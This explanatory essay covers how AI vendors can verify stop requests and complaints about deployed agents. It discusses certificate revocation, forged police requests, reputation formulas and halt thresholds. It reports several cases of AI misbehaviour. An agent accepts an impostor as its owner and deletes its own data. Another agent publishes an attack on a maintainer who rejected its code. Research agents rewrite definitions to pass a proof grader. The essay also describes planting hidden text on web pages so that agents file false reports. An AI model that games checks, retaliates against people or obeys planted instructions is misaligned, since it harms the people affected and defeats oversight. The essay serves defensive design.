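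The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules for complaints without that kind of proof. Under its *Latest Baseline Requirements*, a site's owner can ask for revocation, and for most certificates the authority must comply within 24 hours. Anyone else can only file a "Certificate Problem Report". The authority then has 24 hours to investigate and send preliminary findings to the owner and the reporter before it decides whether to revoke. It must revoke within 24 hours if there is evidence of a leaked key, and within five days if there is evidence of misuse.

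AI vendors would do well to adopt this division between owners, who can instruct, and outsiders, who can only inform. The forum's rule that authorities should give a police complaint about illegal activity more weight than a consumer's complaint about undelivered goods is harder to copy safely. It is sensible if the complaint really comes from the police, but it makes a police officer the most useful person to impersonate.

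### The forged key that fooled Symantec

The security researcher Hanno Böck tested whether certificate authorities check the leaked keys that people report to them. *How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key* (Böck, 2017) describes how he registered two domains without revealing his name and obtained a free test certificate for each, one from Symantec and one from Comodo. He then forged a private key for each certificate and posted both on Pastebin, a public text-sharing site. To make his reports less suspicious, he mixed the forgeries with real leaked keys from the same site, three for Symantec certificates and seven for Comodo ones.

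Comodo replied that something was wrong with the key. Symantec revoked every certificate on the list, including the one with the forged key.

The forgery exploited the structure of RSA keys, a common type. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. The private key file usually contains p and q along with a copy of the public key. Böck took the public part from the real certificate, where anybody can read it, and filled in the private part from an unrelated key. With toy numbers, the certificate might have N = 77, and the forged file would contain N = 77 together with the primes 5 and 13. The two copies of N match, but multiplying the primes gives 65, which shows that the file is forged.

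Symantec's check could not distinguish a real private key from a file with the right public part. According to Lifehacker Australia, the company admitted to "a gap" in how it matched public and private keys and said it had corrected the procedure. The mistake was easy to make because most of the instructions Böck found online, including Comodo's own, described the same faulty comparison. A standard function in the widely used OpenSSL software also had this limitation, which its documentation listed as a bug. A better test is to have the reporter sign a random message with the private key and then verify the signature with the public one. ACME's signed requests have this test built in.

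Symantec accepted, as proof of Böck's false claim, something that anyone could put together from public information. His identity and standing were not the problem, since anyone may report a leaked key. A vendor would make the same mistake if it asked someone claiming to be Quillcart's founder for only the company's registration number and address before cancelling the agent's keys. An instance ID is no better as proof, because the agent shows it to every shop it visits.

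Symantec also explained the revocation poorly. It told the domain's owner, who was Böck under another identity, that a log check had found the private key compromised. It said this even after Böck, under his real name, had pointed out that the key was faulty. An ordinary customer would not have known that a stranger's Pastebin entry was the cause, and so could not have pointed out the forgery.

### Proof that suits each reporter

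The operator can prove cryptographically that it has the right to request a shutdown, but most other reporters cannot. They need different kinds of proof depending on who they are, and each kind leaves some question unresolved.

| Reporter | What they can reasonably request | Suitable proof | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A stop to its own agent, without giving a reason | A signature with the operator's key | Whether somebody stole the key |
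| Harmed party | An end to the conduct that harmed them | A signed record of the interaction | Whether the harm happened as described |
| Affected site or platform | An investigation of the agent's visits | Proof of control over the site, plus logs | Whether the logs are accurate |
| Representative, such as a lawyer | Whatever the client could request | A sworn statement of authority from an identifiable person | Whether the client's complaint is true |
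| Bystander | An investigation | Evidence that the recipient can check alone | Little, if the evidence holds up |
| Official | Whatever the law lets that office demand | A call back to the office's public number, and the court order or legal basis | Whether the official has the facts right |
| Another agent | An investigation | A signature that leads to its operator | Whether someone manipulated it |

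A signed record is the strongest evidence a harmed party can have, because the reporter cannot forge the operator's signature. If Quillcart's agent signed each order, and not just its visit to the site, the shop could send the vendor all forty signed orders. But signed records exist only if the operator provides them, and someone running a harmful agent has good reason not to. The gym member who lost a waiting-list place never dealt with the agent, and only the gym had a record of what happened. A vendor that insisted on signed records would therefore mostly receive complaints about agents with conscientious operators, so it should also accept confirmation from a third party such as the gym.

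A website's identity is easier to prove. When somebody requests a certificate through ACME, the certificate authority sends a long random code, and the applicant places it in a file at a set address on the site. The authority then fetches the file. A vendor could do the same with anyone who claims to run a shop that Quillcart's agent attacked. If the retailer's managers posed as thirty real shops, they would fail every check. They could still register thirty new domains for shops that don't exist, but a vendor that checked the registration dates would quickly become suspicious.

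Agents are harder to verify as reporters because an agent with a genuine identity can be acting on a stranger's instructions. In another test described by Shapira and colleagues, an outsider persuaded Ash to follow a written "constitution" that the outsider could edit at any time. New entries led Ash to try to shut down other agents and remove people from the chat server for alleged offences, all from its real account. Ash refused about half of the time at first, but gave in after the outsider reworded the instructions. If a hotline received a signed report from such an agent, the signature would correctly identify the agent and its operator, but the accusation would have come from someone else.

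### Stop commands from a fake owner

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether someone could stop an agent by pretending to own it. A researcher who did not own the agent, Ash, asked it for sensitive information. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, was not Chris's, and refused again.

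The researcher next opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions there, and judged the request by the display name and tone. It accepted the researcher as its owner and followed instructions to shut down, delete its memory and settings files, and hand over administrative access. The researcher needed no technical skill or secret information to do this.

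This is a single demonstration under lax conditions. The researchers had not followed OpenClaw's security advice against sharing an agent among several people or letting strangers message it directly. Ash ran on a model from early 2026, and later models may be harder to fool. Still, the result doesn't depend entirely on the quality of the model, because an impostor who fails in one conversation can start another. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be 92%.

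Software outside the conversation should therefore verify any stop command. An impostor can fake a display name, a confident tone or a plausible emergency, and a model can only estimate how likely these are to be genuine. Ordinary software can check the sender's account ID or signature against a list of people allowed to stop the agent, and get the same answer every time. For Quillcart, this could be a stop button that appears only after the customer has logged in. The button should end the process directly instead of sending the agent a request to stop.

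Verifying requests outside the model also helps the real owner. Summer Yue reportedly typed stop commands to an agent that kept deleting emails. An agent allowed to reject a fake owner's command can also reject the real owner's. Taking the decision away from the model removes the risk that it will obey a fake owner or refuse the real one.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, so it can check the ID in every channel. That would probably have defeated this trick. They acknowledge that the fix works on only one platform, and it still relies on the model to compare the IDs. In their setup the agent could also edit its own instructions, so an impostor who got past the check once could replace the owner's ID with another.

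The case for a looser rule comes from factory machines, which have emergency buttons that anyone can press. An unnecessary stop usually does less harm than an injury, and looking for a password would delay an urgent stop. But only people near the machine can reach its button, whereas anyone in the world can message a public agent. A better way to deal with lost passwords is to prepare a signed stop request in advance. Users of the encryption program PGP can do something similar by creating a signed revocation certificate when they make a key and storing it somewhere safe. The operator would need to protect the stop request, since a thief could use it too.

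### Fake requests from the police

Companies that hold personal data have dealt with impostors for longer than AI vendors have. In the US, police normally need a subpoena or warrant to obtain a customer's details, and getting one can take days. When somebody's life is in danger, police can send an emergency data request without going through a judge. Criminals forge these requests because the urgency gives the recipient a reason to skip the usual checks.

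In 2025 the telecoms company Charter received an emergency email that appeared to come from an officer in Jacksonville, Florida, and within minutes handed over a New York gamer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address. According to Jacobs's *Hackers are pretending to be cops*, the sender belonged to a group that sells personal information. The group had registered jaxsheriff.us, which closely resembles the sheriff's real address, jaxsheriff.org. It used the names and badge numbers of real officers and made its calls appear to come from the department's phone number. A member told *Wired* that the job had taken 20 minutes, and claimed that the group had made as many as 500 such requests and earned over $18,000 in one month. Those totals are the member's own claims, but *Wired* also saw documents and recordings from the group.

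Others have succeeded with much less effort. According to the EFF, a stalker obtained a woman's records from Verizon with a fake search warrant, using an ordinary Proton Mail address and the name of an officer who did not exist. 404 Media reports that Verizon gave him her address and phone logs, and that he then drove, armed with a knife, to where he believed she lived.

These two cases call for different defences. Checking the email address and a list of officers would have exposed the stalker. The Charter request would have passed both checks, because its details were accurate and its address looked right. The US has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, with email addresses ending in .gov, .us, .org and even .com, so a reviewer cannot tell from the ending alone whether an address is official. Criminals have also sent requests from hacked police accounts, where the address is genuine,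 as KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2022.

Calling back works against all of these tricks if the reviewer finds the phone number independently. A forged caller ID only affects incoming calls, and an impersonated officer can say that they sent nothing. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) counts nearly 61,000 complaints about impersonated officials between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. Those scams targeted the public, not companies' legal departments, but they used the same spoofed numbers and borrowed names. *Scammers impersonate cops, use arrest threats to extort victims* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the FBI's advice to use publicly listed contact details instead of those the caller supplies. Calling back this way would also have exposed the fake New Jersey complaint sent to Cloudflare, because the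 Attorney General's office could have disowned it the same day.

Companies are increasingly moving police requests to dedicated websites, according to TechRadar's *Hackers posing as law enforcement are tricking Big Tech*. Officers are vetted before they can use these portals, so most of the checking happens before an emergency, though an impostor with a stolen login could still get through. In 2022, a start-up founded by a former FBI agent began rating the trustworthiness of police requesters by their record.

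AI vendors should expect the impostors who send fake data requests to send fake shutdown requests too. The victim of a fake data request may never learn of it, and nobody can take the information back. Quillcart would notice a shutdown within minutes, and could quickly expose the fraud if the vendor told it which office had supposedly asked. But a vendor that thinks a halt is easy to reverse may check less carefully before imposing one.

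Even an officer whose identity has been confirmed may lack the authority to order a shutdown. A Florida detective can report Quillcart's agent, as anyone can, but usually needs a court order or a specific legal power to force a vendor in another state to close an account. The reviewer should ask for the supporting document and confirm it with the court that issued it. This check would probably have caught the forged US county court papers in the Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed.

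### Proving that reporters are different people

A reviewer who receives two hundred complaints about Quillcart may not need to know who sent them, but it would help a great deal to know whether they came from two hundred people or from one person with two hundred email accounts. A personhood credential, a proposed form of digital identification, could show this without revealing anyone's identity.

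An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. It then certifies a secret number s stored only on the applicant's device. When the person files a report, the device sends a cryptographic proof that it holds a certified secret, without revealing the secret or the person's name. It also sends a pseudonym P = f(s, c), where c is the name of the reporting channel and f is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse.

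A person always has the same pseudonym on one channel, so a second report from them is easy to recognise. Another channel has a different c, which produces a different pseudonym, so the two channels cannot link the pseudonyms to the same person. If a channel also included the reported agent's name in the calculation, it would count each person once per agent, but could no longer detect that one reporter had complained about fifty different agents.

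The credential would have limited the two T-shirt sellers to two identities instead of 65 accounts. It would have done less against the Chinese operation, whose roughly 300 operators ran thousands of fake accounts. They could still have filed about 300 reports against one target, each from a real person, or about 900 if the channel accepted credentials from three issuers that didn't compare their records. Four friends could have hidden an add-on under ClawHub's apparent earlier rule, which required more than three reports. The credential can limit how many times one person reports, but it doesn't show whether that person has been harmed or is telling the truth. The retailer could ask its staff to complain as easily as it could invent customers.

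Requiring credentials also creates new problems. Some people would sell or lend theirs, and others could not report because they lack the documents an issuer asks for. A hotline built for agents also cannot reasonably require its users to be human. It could instead require each agent to carry proof that a person is behind it, so that an operator with a thousand agents would still count as one reporter.

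### Anonymous reporters and retaliation

The main argument for making reporters identify themselves is that people behave better when somebody can find them. A named reporter risks their reputation, their account and, if they knowingly lie, a lawsuit. YouTube's figures are consistent with this, since reviewers judged requests from its public form abusive far more often than those from its restricted tools. The comparison is imperfect because the restricted tools mostly serve professionals, who might behave better anyway. The recipient can also ask a named reporter for more evidence, which often decides whether a vague complaint is usable.

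Asking for a name without checking it doesn't deter liars, as Google's form showed, and it takes away honest reporters' privacy. The EU's Digital Services Act waives its name requirement for reports of child sexual abuse offences, where being identified could deter people from reporting.

Reporters have good reasons to worry about exposure. Scott Shambaugh, who writes The Shamblog, is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he closed a code change submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a human who understands each change. The agent then searched his past contributions and personal information and published a post that gave his full name, accused him of prejudice and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh thought the attack had little effect on him but would have worked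 on the right person.

Shambaugh had not asked anyone to shut the agent down, but he had made a minor decision against it under his own name, as a reporter would, and that was enough for the agent to find him. He believed that probably no human had told it to write the post. The Decoder's early article *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* noted that the agent was still active and that nobody had claimed responsibility. The operator eventually came forward anonymously, according to a summary of a later Shamblog post, so Shambaugh was exposed after enforcing the rules while the person responsible for the agent was not. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* adds that Shambaugh lost much of his privacy by speaking out, and that some media coverage included quotations that AI had made up.

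This is one case, and most agents do not retaliate. But human operators can retaliate without an AI's help. A small shop that gets a third of its sales through Quillcart would hesitate to complain about it by name.

A compromise is confidential reporting, in which the vendor verifies the reporter's identity but does not reveal it to the operator. This keeps most of the deterrent, because the vendor can still act against a liar. Confidentiality is hard to keep, though, because the details of a complaint often reveal its source. If only one shop received forty kettle orders on a particular afternoon, Quillcart will know who complained. The vendor could instead ask Quillcart to account for every large order that day. That would produce the relevant records without pointing to one shop, although Quillcart would have more trouble answering an accusation it could only partly see.

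A reporter's confidentiality also depends on the vendor not being tricked into revealing their details. The impostors who tricked Charter and Verizon were after names and addresses, and an operator with a grudge could pay someone to send the vendor a fake police request for the reporter's details. The vendor therefore needs to verify such requests with the same call back it uses for shutdown requests. It is safest not to collect the reporter's name when the vendor doesn't need it.

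Whether the vendor needs to know who the reporter is depends mostly on the evidence. If a report gives an order number and the vendor can find the order and the agent's instructions in its own logs, the reporter's name adds almost nothing, just as a leaked key can be tested no matter who found it. If the only evidence is the reporter's description of what happened, the vendor has to judge the person as well as the story, so it should know who that person is. Accepting anonymous reports that can be checked would protect people like Shambaugh, but it would also give the vendor more reports to check. A personhood credential could keep that number manageable by limiting how many reports each person can file.

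## Weighting reports by the reporter's record

When a vendor cannot check a complaint against its own logs, it can at least consider how often the reporter has been right before. Online auction sites have rated buyers and sellers by their past dealings since the 1990s, and a reporting channel could rate reporters in the same way, though it would be vulnerable to the same kinds of cheating.

### The beta reputation score

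Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula for turning a record into a number. If a recipient has upheld r of a reporter's past reports and rejected s of them, the score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A reporter with 18 upheld and 2 rejected reports scores 19/22, or 0.86. A reporter with no record scores 1/2. The simple share of upheld reports would give 1.0 to a reporter whose only report was upheld, whereas this formula gives 0.67.

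The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming that, before any reports are settled, every value of a reporter's unknown chance p of being right is equally likely. Updating on the settled reports gives a beta distribution for p with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and the score is the average of that distribution.

The average score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A newcomer and a reporter with 20 upheld and 20 rejected reports both score 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.29 for the newcomer and 0.08 for the veteran. The vendor has no record for the newcomer, but it knows the veteran has been wrong half the time. A channel should therefore show its reviewers the numbers of upheld and rejected reports as well as the score.

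The score is also only as accurate as the decisions behind it. If Google had scored the two T-shirt sellers by how many of their notices succeeded, they would have looked reliable until somebody investigated. "Upheld" has to mean that a reviewer confirmed the claim, and a report that nobody could confirm or refute should not change the score. The formula also accepts fractions, so if the retailer complains that Quillcart's agent guessed passwords and visited too often, and only the second claim is true, the vendor can add 0.5 to each count.

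### How reporters can game the score

The formula assumes that a reporter's chance of being right is the same for every report, but a dishonest reporter can choose which report to falsify and which name to file it under.

The easiest way to game these scores is to abandon a bad record. Someone with 2 upheld and 10 rejected reports scores 0.21 but can return to 0.5 by opening a new account, a weakness Jøsang and Ismail noted in 2002. New accounts also make a Sybil attack easy. If a channel adds up the scores of everyone who complains, thirty new accounts contribute 15 points, about fifteen times as much as the most reliable reporter could.

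A patient attacker can instead build up a good record first. The retailer's managers could truthfully report 40 agents that are obviously sending spam and reach a score of 41/42, or 0.98. They could even set up those agents themselves. They could then falsely report Quillcart. If the vendor found out, their score would fall only to 0.95, and the vendor would have to catch 40 false reports to bring it down to a newcomer's 0.5.

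Jøsang and Ismail describe a case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Reporters could similarly improve each other's records if a channel upheld a report merely because other reporters agreed with it.

### Remedies and their cost to first-time victims

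A channel can remove the incentive to start over as a new reporter by giving newcomers a lower score. For example, it can start everyone with more imaginary rejections, so that the formula becomes (r + 1) / (r + s + 10) and a newcomer scores 0.10.

Jøsang and Ismail's own rule for weighting feedback by its source is even stricter. Under this rule, a complaint from a reporter with r upheld and s rejected reports counts as 2r / (2r + 3s + 6) of a complaint. The table compares the three calculations.

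| Reporter's record | Basic score | Score with a low start | Weight of one complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 upheld | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 2 upheld, 10 rejected | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 18 upheld, 2 rejected | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 40 upheld | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 40 upheld, 1 rejected | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Under either remedy, the reporter with ten rejections has no reason to open a new account. Thirty new accounts add up to 3 points if newcomers start with a low weight, and to nothing under the stricter rule. But the gym member with one complaint is also a newcomer. The stricter rule gives that complaint no weight, yet it still gives a little to a complaint from somebody who has been wrong ten times out of twelve. The patient attacker loses least, because 40 true reports outweigh almost any starting penalty.

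A channel can also tie each score to an identity that is expensive to replace, such as a registered company or an account with a deposit. If the deposit were $100, returned when the vendor upheld a report, the deposits for 65 accounts would total $6,500, which a large retailer could easily afford. A gym member might not risk $100 over a waiting list, especially without access to the gym's records. A personhood credential would cost the gym member less, but they could get one only with the right documents.

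Weighting reports by their stakes is meant to counter an attacker who builds a good record in order to abuse it later. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that trivial ones cannot build a reputation. If a spam report had a weight of 0.1, the retailer's 40 true reports would add only 4 to r and produce a basic score of 0.83 instead of 0.98. With the low start as well, the score would be 0.36. A false request to close an account, with a weight of 20, would cut the basic score from 0.83 to 0.19.

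The same weight would penalize honest mistakes. A newcomer who reported a serious danger in good faith but turned out to be wrong would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. People who knew this might report only small problems, although large ones are the most important to report. A fairer version would reserve the heavy penalty for reports the vendor can show were knowingly false, but proving what a reporter knew is much harder than proving they were wrong.

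Jøsang and Ismail also propose forgetting, in which each new report reduces the weight of all earlier ones. If each report cut the older weights by a tenth, 40 upheld reports would give a score of 0.92, and seven false reports in a row would then take it below 0.5. Forgetting doesn't disadvantage first-time victims, because they have no earlier reports. But a liar can also use it to reduce the weight of a false report by following it with easy true ones.

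All of these remedies work better against repeat offenders than against somebody who needs to lie only once. The retailer does not care about its score after Quillcart has closed. The score is therefore more useful for deciding which complaints to read first than which to believe. A reviewer should still look up an order number when the reporter's score is low, so that a first-time victim with checkable evidence would lose only some time. No formula can remove the disadvantage for a first-time victim without such evidence.

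### Trusted-reporter status

Some systems give selected reporters a special status instead of building up a score over time. Under Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can name an organisation a "trusted flagger". The applicant must show that it has expertise in finding illegal content, is independent of online platforms, and submits notices diligently, accurately and objectively. Platforms must then handle its notices first and without undue delay, but they still have to judge whether each notice is right.

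Trusted flaggers must publish a report at least once a year on the notices they sent and what the platforms did with them. If a platform has information that a flagger has sent a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it must inform the regulator. The regulator suspends the flagger's trusted status during any investigation it opens, and can revoke it after giving the flagger a chance to respond.

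The law does not set an error rate for granting or revoking the status. The test for revoking it, "a significant number" of bad notices, fits carelessness better than betrayal. A trusted organisation that sent one false notice on behalf of a member company would probably keep its status. The rules cover illegal content on online platforms, so an AI vendor would have to adopt them voluntarily for complaints about its customers' agents.

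PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages, acts more directly on trusted reports. Its administrators quarantine suspicious packages based on reports from security researchers they trust. Nobody can install a quarantined package while the administrators examine it, and they can release it if the reports were wrong. This suits packages because their code stays the same, so an administrator, unlike a vendor reviewing an agent's past visit, can see exactly what the researcher saw.

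Neither a high volume of reports nor professional standing is good evidence of accuracy. Enforcity sent 838 notices to Automattic in one half-year, more than a third of all it received, so a channel that ranked reporters by volume would have put Enforcity at the top. If all 838 counted as rejected, its basic score would be 1/840, or about 0.001.

The case for weighting reports by the reporter's standing is stronger, given YouTube's figures for its restricted tools, though the professionals who use those tools also have more practice and often use automated matching. But BrandShield was also a professional reporter, and its reports set off the itch.io outage. A vendor can reasonably let a security company skip the queue at first, as long as the vendor then counts the company's mistakes like anyone else's.

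Trusted status also makes an account worth stealing. Somebody who hacked a trusted security company's account would not need to file 40 true reports first. The vendor could limit the damage by calling a trusted reporter when the subject of its complaints suddenly changes.

### Agents that report other agents

The agents behind the two hotlines of September 2026 have no track record yet, and the evidence on whether they make good reporters is mixed. Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* is the most detailed test. It appeared on 3 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* The researchers had planned to study how a large group of agents collaborates, not cheating.

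*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a team gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. The agents could use a public board, private messages and a shared library that received every accepted solution. Their instructions forbade cheating, but only the automatic grader enforced that rule.

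The agents had honestly solved 37 problems in about an hour when one of them, prover-theta, got stuck. It noticed that the grader blocked only four Lean commands, and that it could still redefine the symbols in a conjecture, which made an unproven statement trivially true without changing its text. Other agents found the trick in the library, and within about 27 minutes they had used it on the remaining 34 problems.

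*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, in the final count, 9% of the agents exploited the flaw, another 5% joined them after first following the rules, 24% became whistleblowers, and 62% never noticed. Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 24 opposed it, although nobody had told them to police each other.

Their reports were unusually good. One agent, prover-rho, tested the flaw, confirmed that a fraudulent proof would pass, and filed a bug report explaining how. Others proposed specific repairs to the grader. When warnings to other agents achieved little, some used the bug-report tool to tell the organisers about the cheating, according to Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen*. But nobody was monitoring the bug reports live, and the agents could not remove a false proof or block a cheat.

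The whistleblowers also had something to gain, because a problem closed as soon as the grader accepted a solution, and every fraudulent proof took a problem away from the honest agents. Some of these agents asked for the cheats to lose their credit and for the problems to be reopened. The retailer has a similar interest in reporting Quillcart. The whistleblowers' interest did little harm to the quality of their reports in DeepMind's experiment, because the suspicious proofs were in the library and any agent could test them. The result is weak evidence of how agents would behave if they could profit from an accusation that nobody could check.

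The agents in the Hugging Face incident did much worse. In their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) searched about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's agents for any attempt to alert humans to the hacking or cheating. They found three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so, but none in which it did. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one. One posted its concern on the message board the agents were using to coordinate. Another called the activity malicious and refused to join in, but told nobody outside the group.

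OpenAI's own models did much of the searching, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had slanted its analysis, so they may have missed a few reports, but they would need to have missed a great many to close the gap with DeepMind's 24%.

DeepMind's agents had a feedback tool and lost problems to the agents that cheated, whereas many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, so cheating helped them all, and they had no official way to report it. The new hotlines let agents report, but don't give them a reason to. A vendor should therefore not take silence from the agents that deal with Quillcart's agent as evidence that Quillcart's agent behaves well.

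Encouraging agents to report more has its own risks. The Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine told Cadena 3 that training agents to inform on each other could teach them the wrong norms. He pointed to the many grey areas and warned of automated surveillance that would make people careful about what they tell an AI. Agents that report every grey area would also submit many mistaken reports in good faith, and somebody would have to check each one before any score could reflect it.

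### Copies of one model as witnesses

Suppose ten agents report that Quillcart's agent stole a password, and each would wrongly accuse an innocent agent one time in ten. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would accuse an innocent agent would be one in ten billion. If all ten ran the same model and read the same page, so that they tended to make the same mistakes, the chance would be close to one in ten.

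Real cases lie in between. Statisticians estimate how many independent witnesses a group is worth with n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the group's size and ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly its members' errors are correlated. With ρ at 0.5, DeepMind's 24 whistleblowers would be worth about two independent witnesses. Nobody has measured ρ for agents' reports, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Jøsang and Ismail's method for combining feedback assumes independent sources and does not allow the same feedback to count twice.

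The 24 agents shared a model, most of their instructions and a library, and they influenced each other. Davide Paglieri, the study's lead author, told Diario Popular that after one agent reported the cheating publicly, more and more joined the "resistance", as fast as the cheating had spread. Those agents were right, but a convincing false accusation might have gathered supporters in the same way. A channel should therefore count separate pieces of evidence instead of separate reporters. The test that prover-rho ran was stronger evidence than any number of agents repeating its conclusion.

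A shared model also makes an agent's record less reliable. Ramil and colleagues point out that an operator can build a high reputation under one identifier and then secretly replace the model behind it. Upgrades by honest operators cause a similar problem, since the new model may judge a suspicious situation differently. A channel could record which model produced each report and give less weight to a record after a change, but in most cases it would have to rely on the operator to disclose the change.

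### Planted text and borrowed reputations

An attacker may not need a good reputation if they can get an agent that has one to file the report. An AI model receives instructions and ordinary content as one stream of text, so a sentence on a web page can change what an agent does.

Website owners may already be using instructions aimed at machines to identify bots. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces an email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous agent that had surveyed sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. Of the 257 sites that required an application, eight reportedly had instructions for machines in the form. One told bots to ignore everything above and answer 24 + 24. Another used 59 invisible characters to tell applicants to list "safety" among their interests, which would identify any applicant who did so as a program.

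Schneier, a well-known security expert, did not verify the survey and could not confirm that an AI had written the email. When a commenter suspected that the writer was a person pretending to be an AI, Schneier replied, "Possibly." The AI Contact Hotline bars human callers, but it has the same difficulty confirming that a caller is an AI.

The retailer could use this trick against Quillcart by hiding a line on a product page saying that Quillcart's agent had been caught there stealing card numbers and that visiting agents should report it. Some shopping agents that read the page might already carry the ready-made reporting instructions that Heute described, so they would need only the false evidence. Each would send a report under its own identity, with a real signature and perhaps a long record of accurate reports. A person who opened the page would see nothing unusual.

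A score would make this attack stronger, because the vendor would trust agents that had been accurate before. When the vendor discovered the error, it would lower the deceived agents' scores but not the retailer's. The best defence is to require every agent to attach the text that led to its report. If ten reports trace back to one page on the retailer's site, the vendor has one accusation from an interested party. It should then record the result against the retailer rather than the agents, although it may struggle to prove who planted the text.

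## Deciding how far to halt an agent on an unproven report

A vendor may find the right account, verify who complained and look up the complainant's record, and still not know whether Quillcart's agent did anything wrong. Investigating the agent's conduct takes hours or days, and in the meantime the vendor has to risk either leaving a harmful agent running or stopping a legitimate one.

### The break-even probability

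Let p be the probability that the report is true. Let H be the harm per hour that a halt would prevent if the report is true, and L the loss per hour that it would cause if the agent is innocent. On average, a halt prevents pH of harm per hour and causes a loss of (1 − p)L. It is worth imposing when pH > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (H + L)

Suppose Quillcart's agent can place at most 20 orders an hour of up to $50 each. A faulty agent could then waste $1,000 an hour, while stopping one that works properly would cost $200 an hour. The threshold is 200/1,200, or about one in six. If the chance that the report is true is higher than that, the vendor should halt the agent, even if it is probably working properly.

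H includes only future harm that the halt can prevent. If the forty kettles arrived last week and the agent has behaved normally since, H is close to zero and no value of p justifies a halt. The customer needs a refund, which a halt doesn't provide.

An attacker can influence L by choosing when to complain. If Quillcart would lose $5,000 an hour on the evening before a holiday, the threshold rises to 0.83. Some losses also occur however short the halt is, so a brief halt is not always a mild one. If stopping the agent ruins $600 worth of half-finished orders, a one-hour halt costs an innocent Quillcart $800 and is justified only if p is at least 0.44. Spread over a 24-hour halt, the same $600 adds only $25 an hour, and the threshold falls to 0.18.

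The formula also gives a poor answer if the vendor counts only its own losses. Losing Quillcart might cost the vendor a dollar an hour in fees, while a harmful agent left running might cost it $1,000 an hour in refunds and bad publicity. Its threshold would then be about 0.001, so it would halt almost any agent that drew a complaint.

### How false reports lower the odds

The number of false reports affects p but not the threshold. Suppose a vendor hosts 10,000 agents, 2% of them misbehave, and people report half of those. That gives 100 true reports. If people also mistakenly report 1% of the 9,800 innocent agents, there are 98 false reports, and p is 100/198, or 0.51, which is easily high enough to justify a full halt.

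If attackers raise the share of innocent agents reported to 20%, there are still 100 true reports but 1,960 false ones, so p falls to 0.05. An honest victim's complaint looks the same as before but no longer justifies a full halt. These rates are invented because nobody has measured them for agents, and false-notice rates from copyright systems are a poor substitute.

A cheaper measure can still make sense. The vendor or Quillcart could hold any order for more than five of the same item until the customer confirms it. If the hold prevented $800 of the $1,000 in harm and cost an innocent Quillcart $20 an hour in delayed orders, its threshold would be 20/820, or 0.024. The table compares both measures with doing nothing.

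| Innocent agents reported | Probability that a report is true | Full halt (threshold 0.17) | Narrow pause (threshold 0.024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 5% | 0.17 | Barely worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 20% | 0.05 | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 40% | 0.025 | Not worthwhile | Barely worthwhile |

When a narrow pause is available, the threshold for a full halt rises above 0.17. The full halt prevents $200 more harm per hour than the pause but costs an innocent operator $180 more per hour, so it is the better choice only when p exceeds 180/380, or about 0.47. At a p of 0.3, the full halt saves an average of $160 an hour and the pause saves $226.

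Narrow measures may also reduce the number of false reports. The retailer wants to win customers back from Quillcart, and delaying a few bulk orders will do little to help it. It has a much stronger reason to lie if the vendor closes accounts on weak evidence.

### Halts from narrow to wide

The vendor should ask for more evidence as a halt becomes more damaging or harder to undo. The periods in this table don't come from a standard, and a vendor would need to adjust them to the agent's work.

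| Halt | Effect on Quillcart | Evidence it should need | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with the reporter | The agent stops visiting one shop | Proof that the reporter controls the shop's website | When the shop agrees |
| Rate limit | The agent places at most five orders an hour | A specific complaint that the vendor's logs do not contradict | After three days |
| One permission withdrawn | The agent compares prices but cannot pay | A record of the disputed payments from the shop, bank or customer | After one day, unless a reviewer renews it |
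| Timed pause with state saved | Every instance stops and can later resume its order | A record from someone other than the reporter that points to continuing harm | After a few hours, unless a reviewer renews it |
| Revocation | The agent's keys stop working permanently | Confirmed misuse, or proof that a key has leaked | Never; Quillcart needs new keys |
| Account closure | Quillcart loses the vendor's service | Confirmed misuse that is deliberate or repeated, reviewed by a person | Only if the vendor reopens the account |

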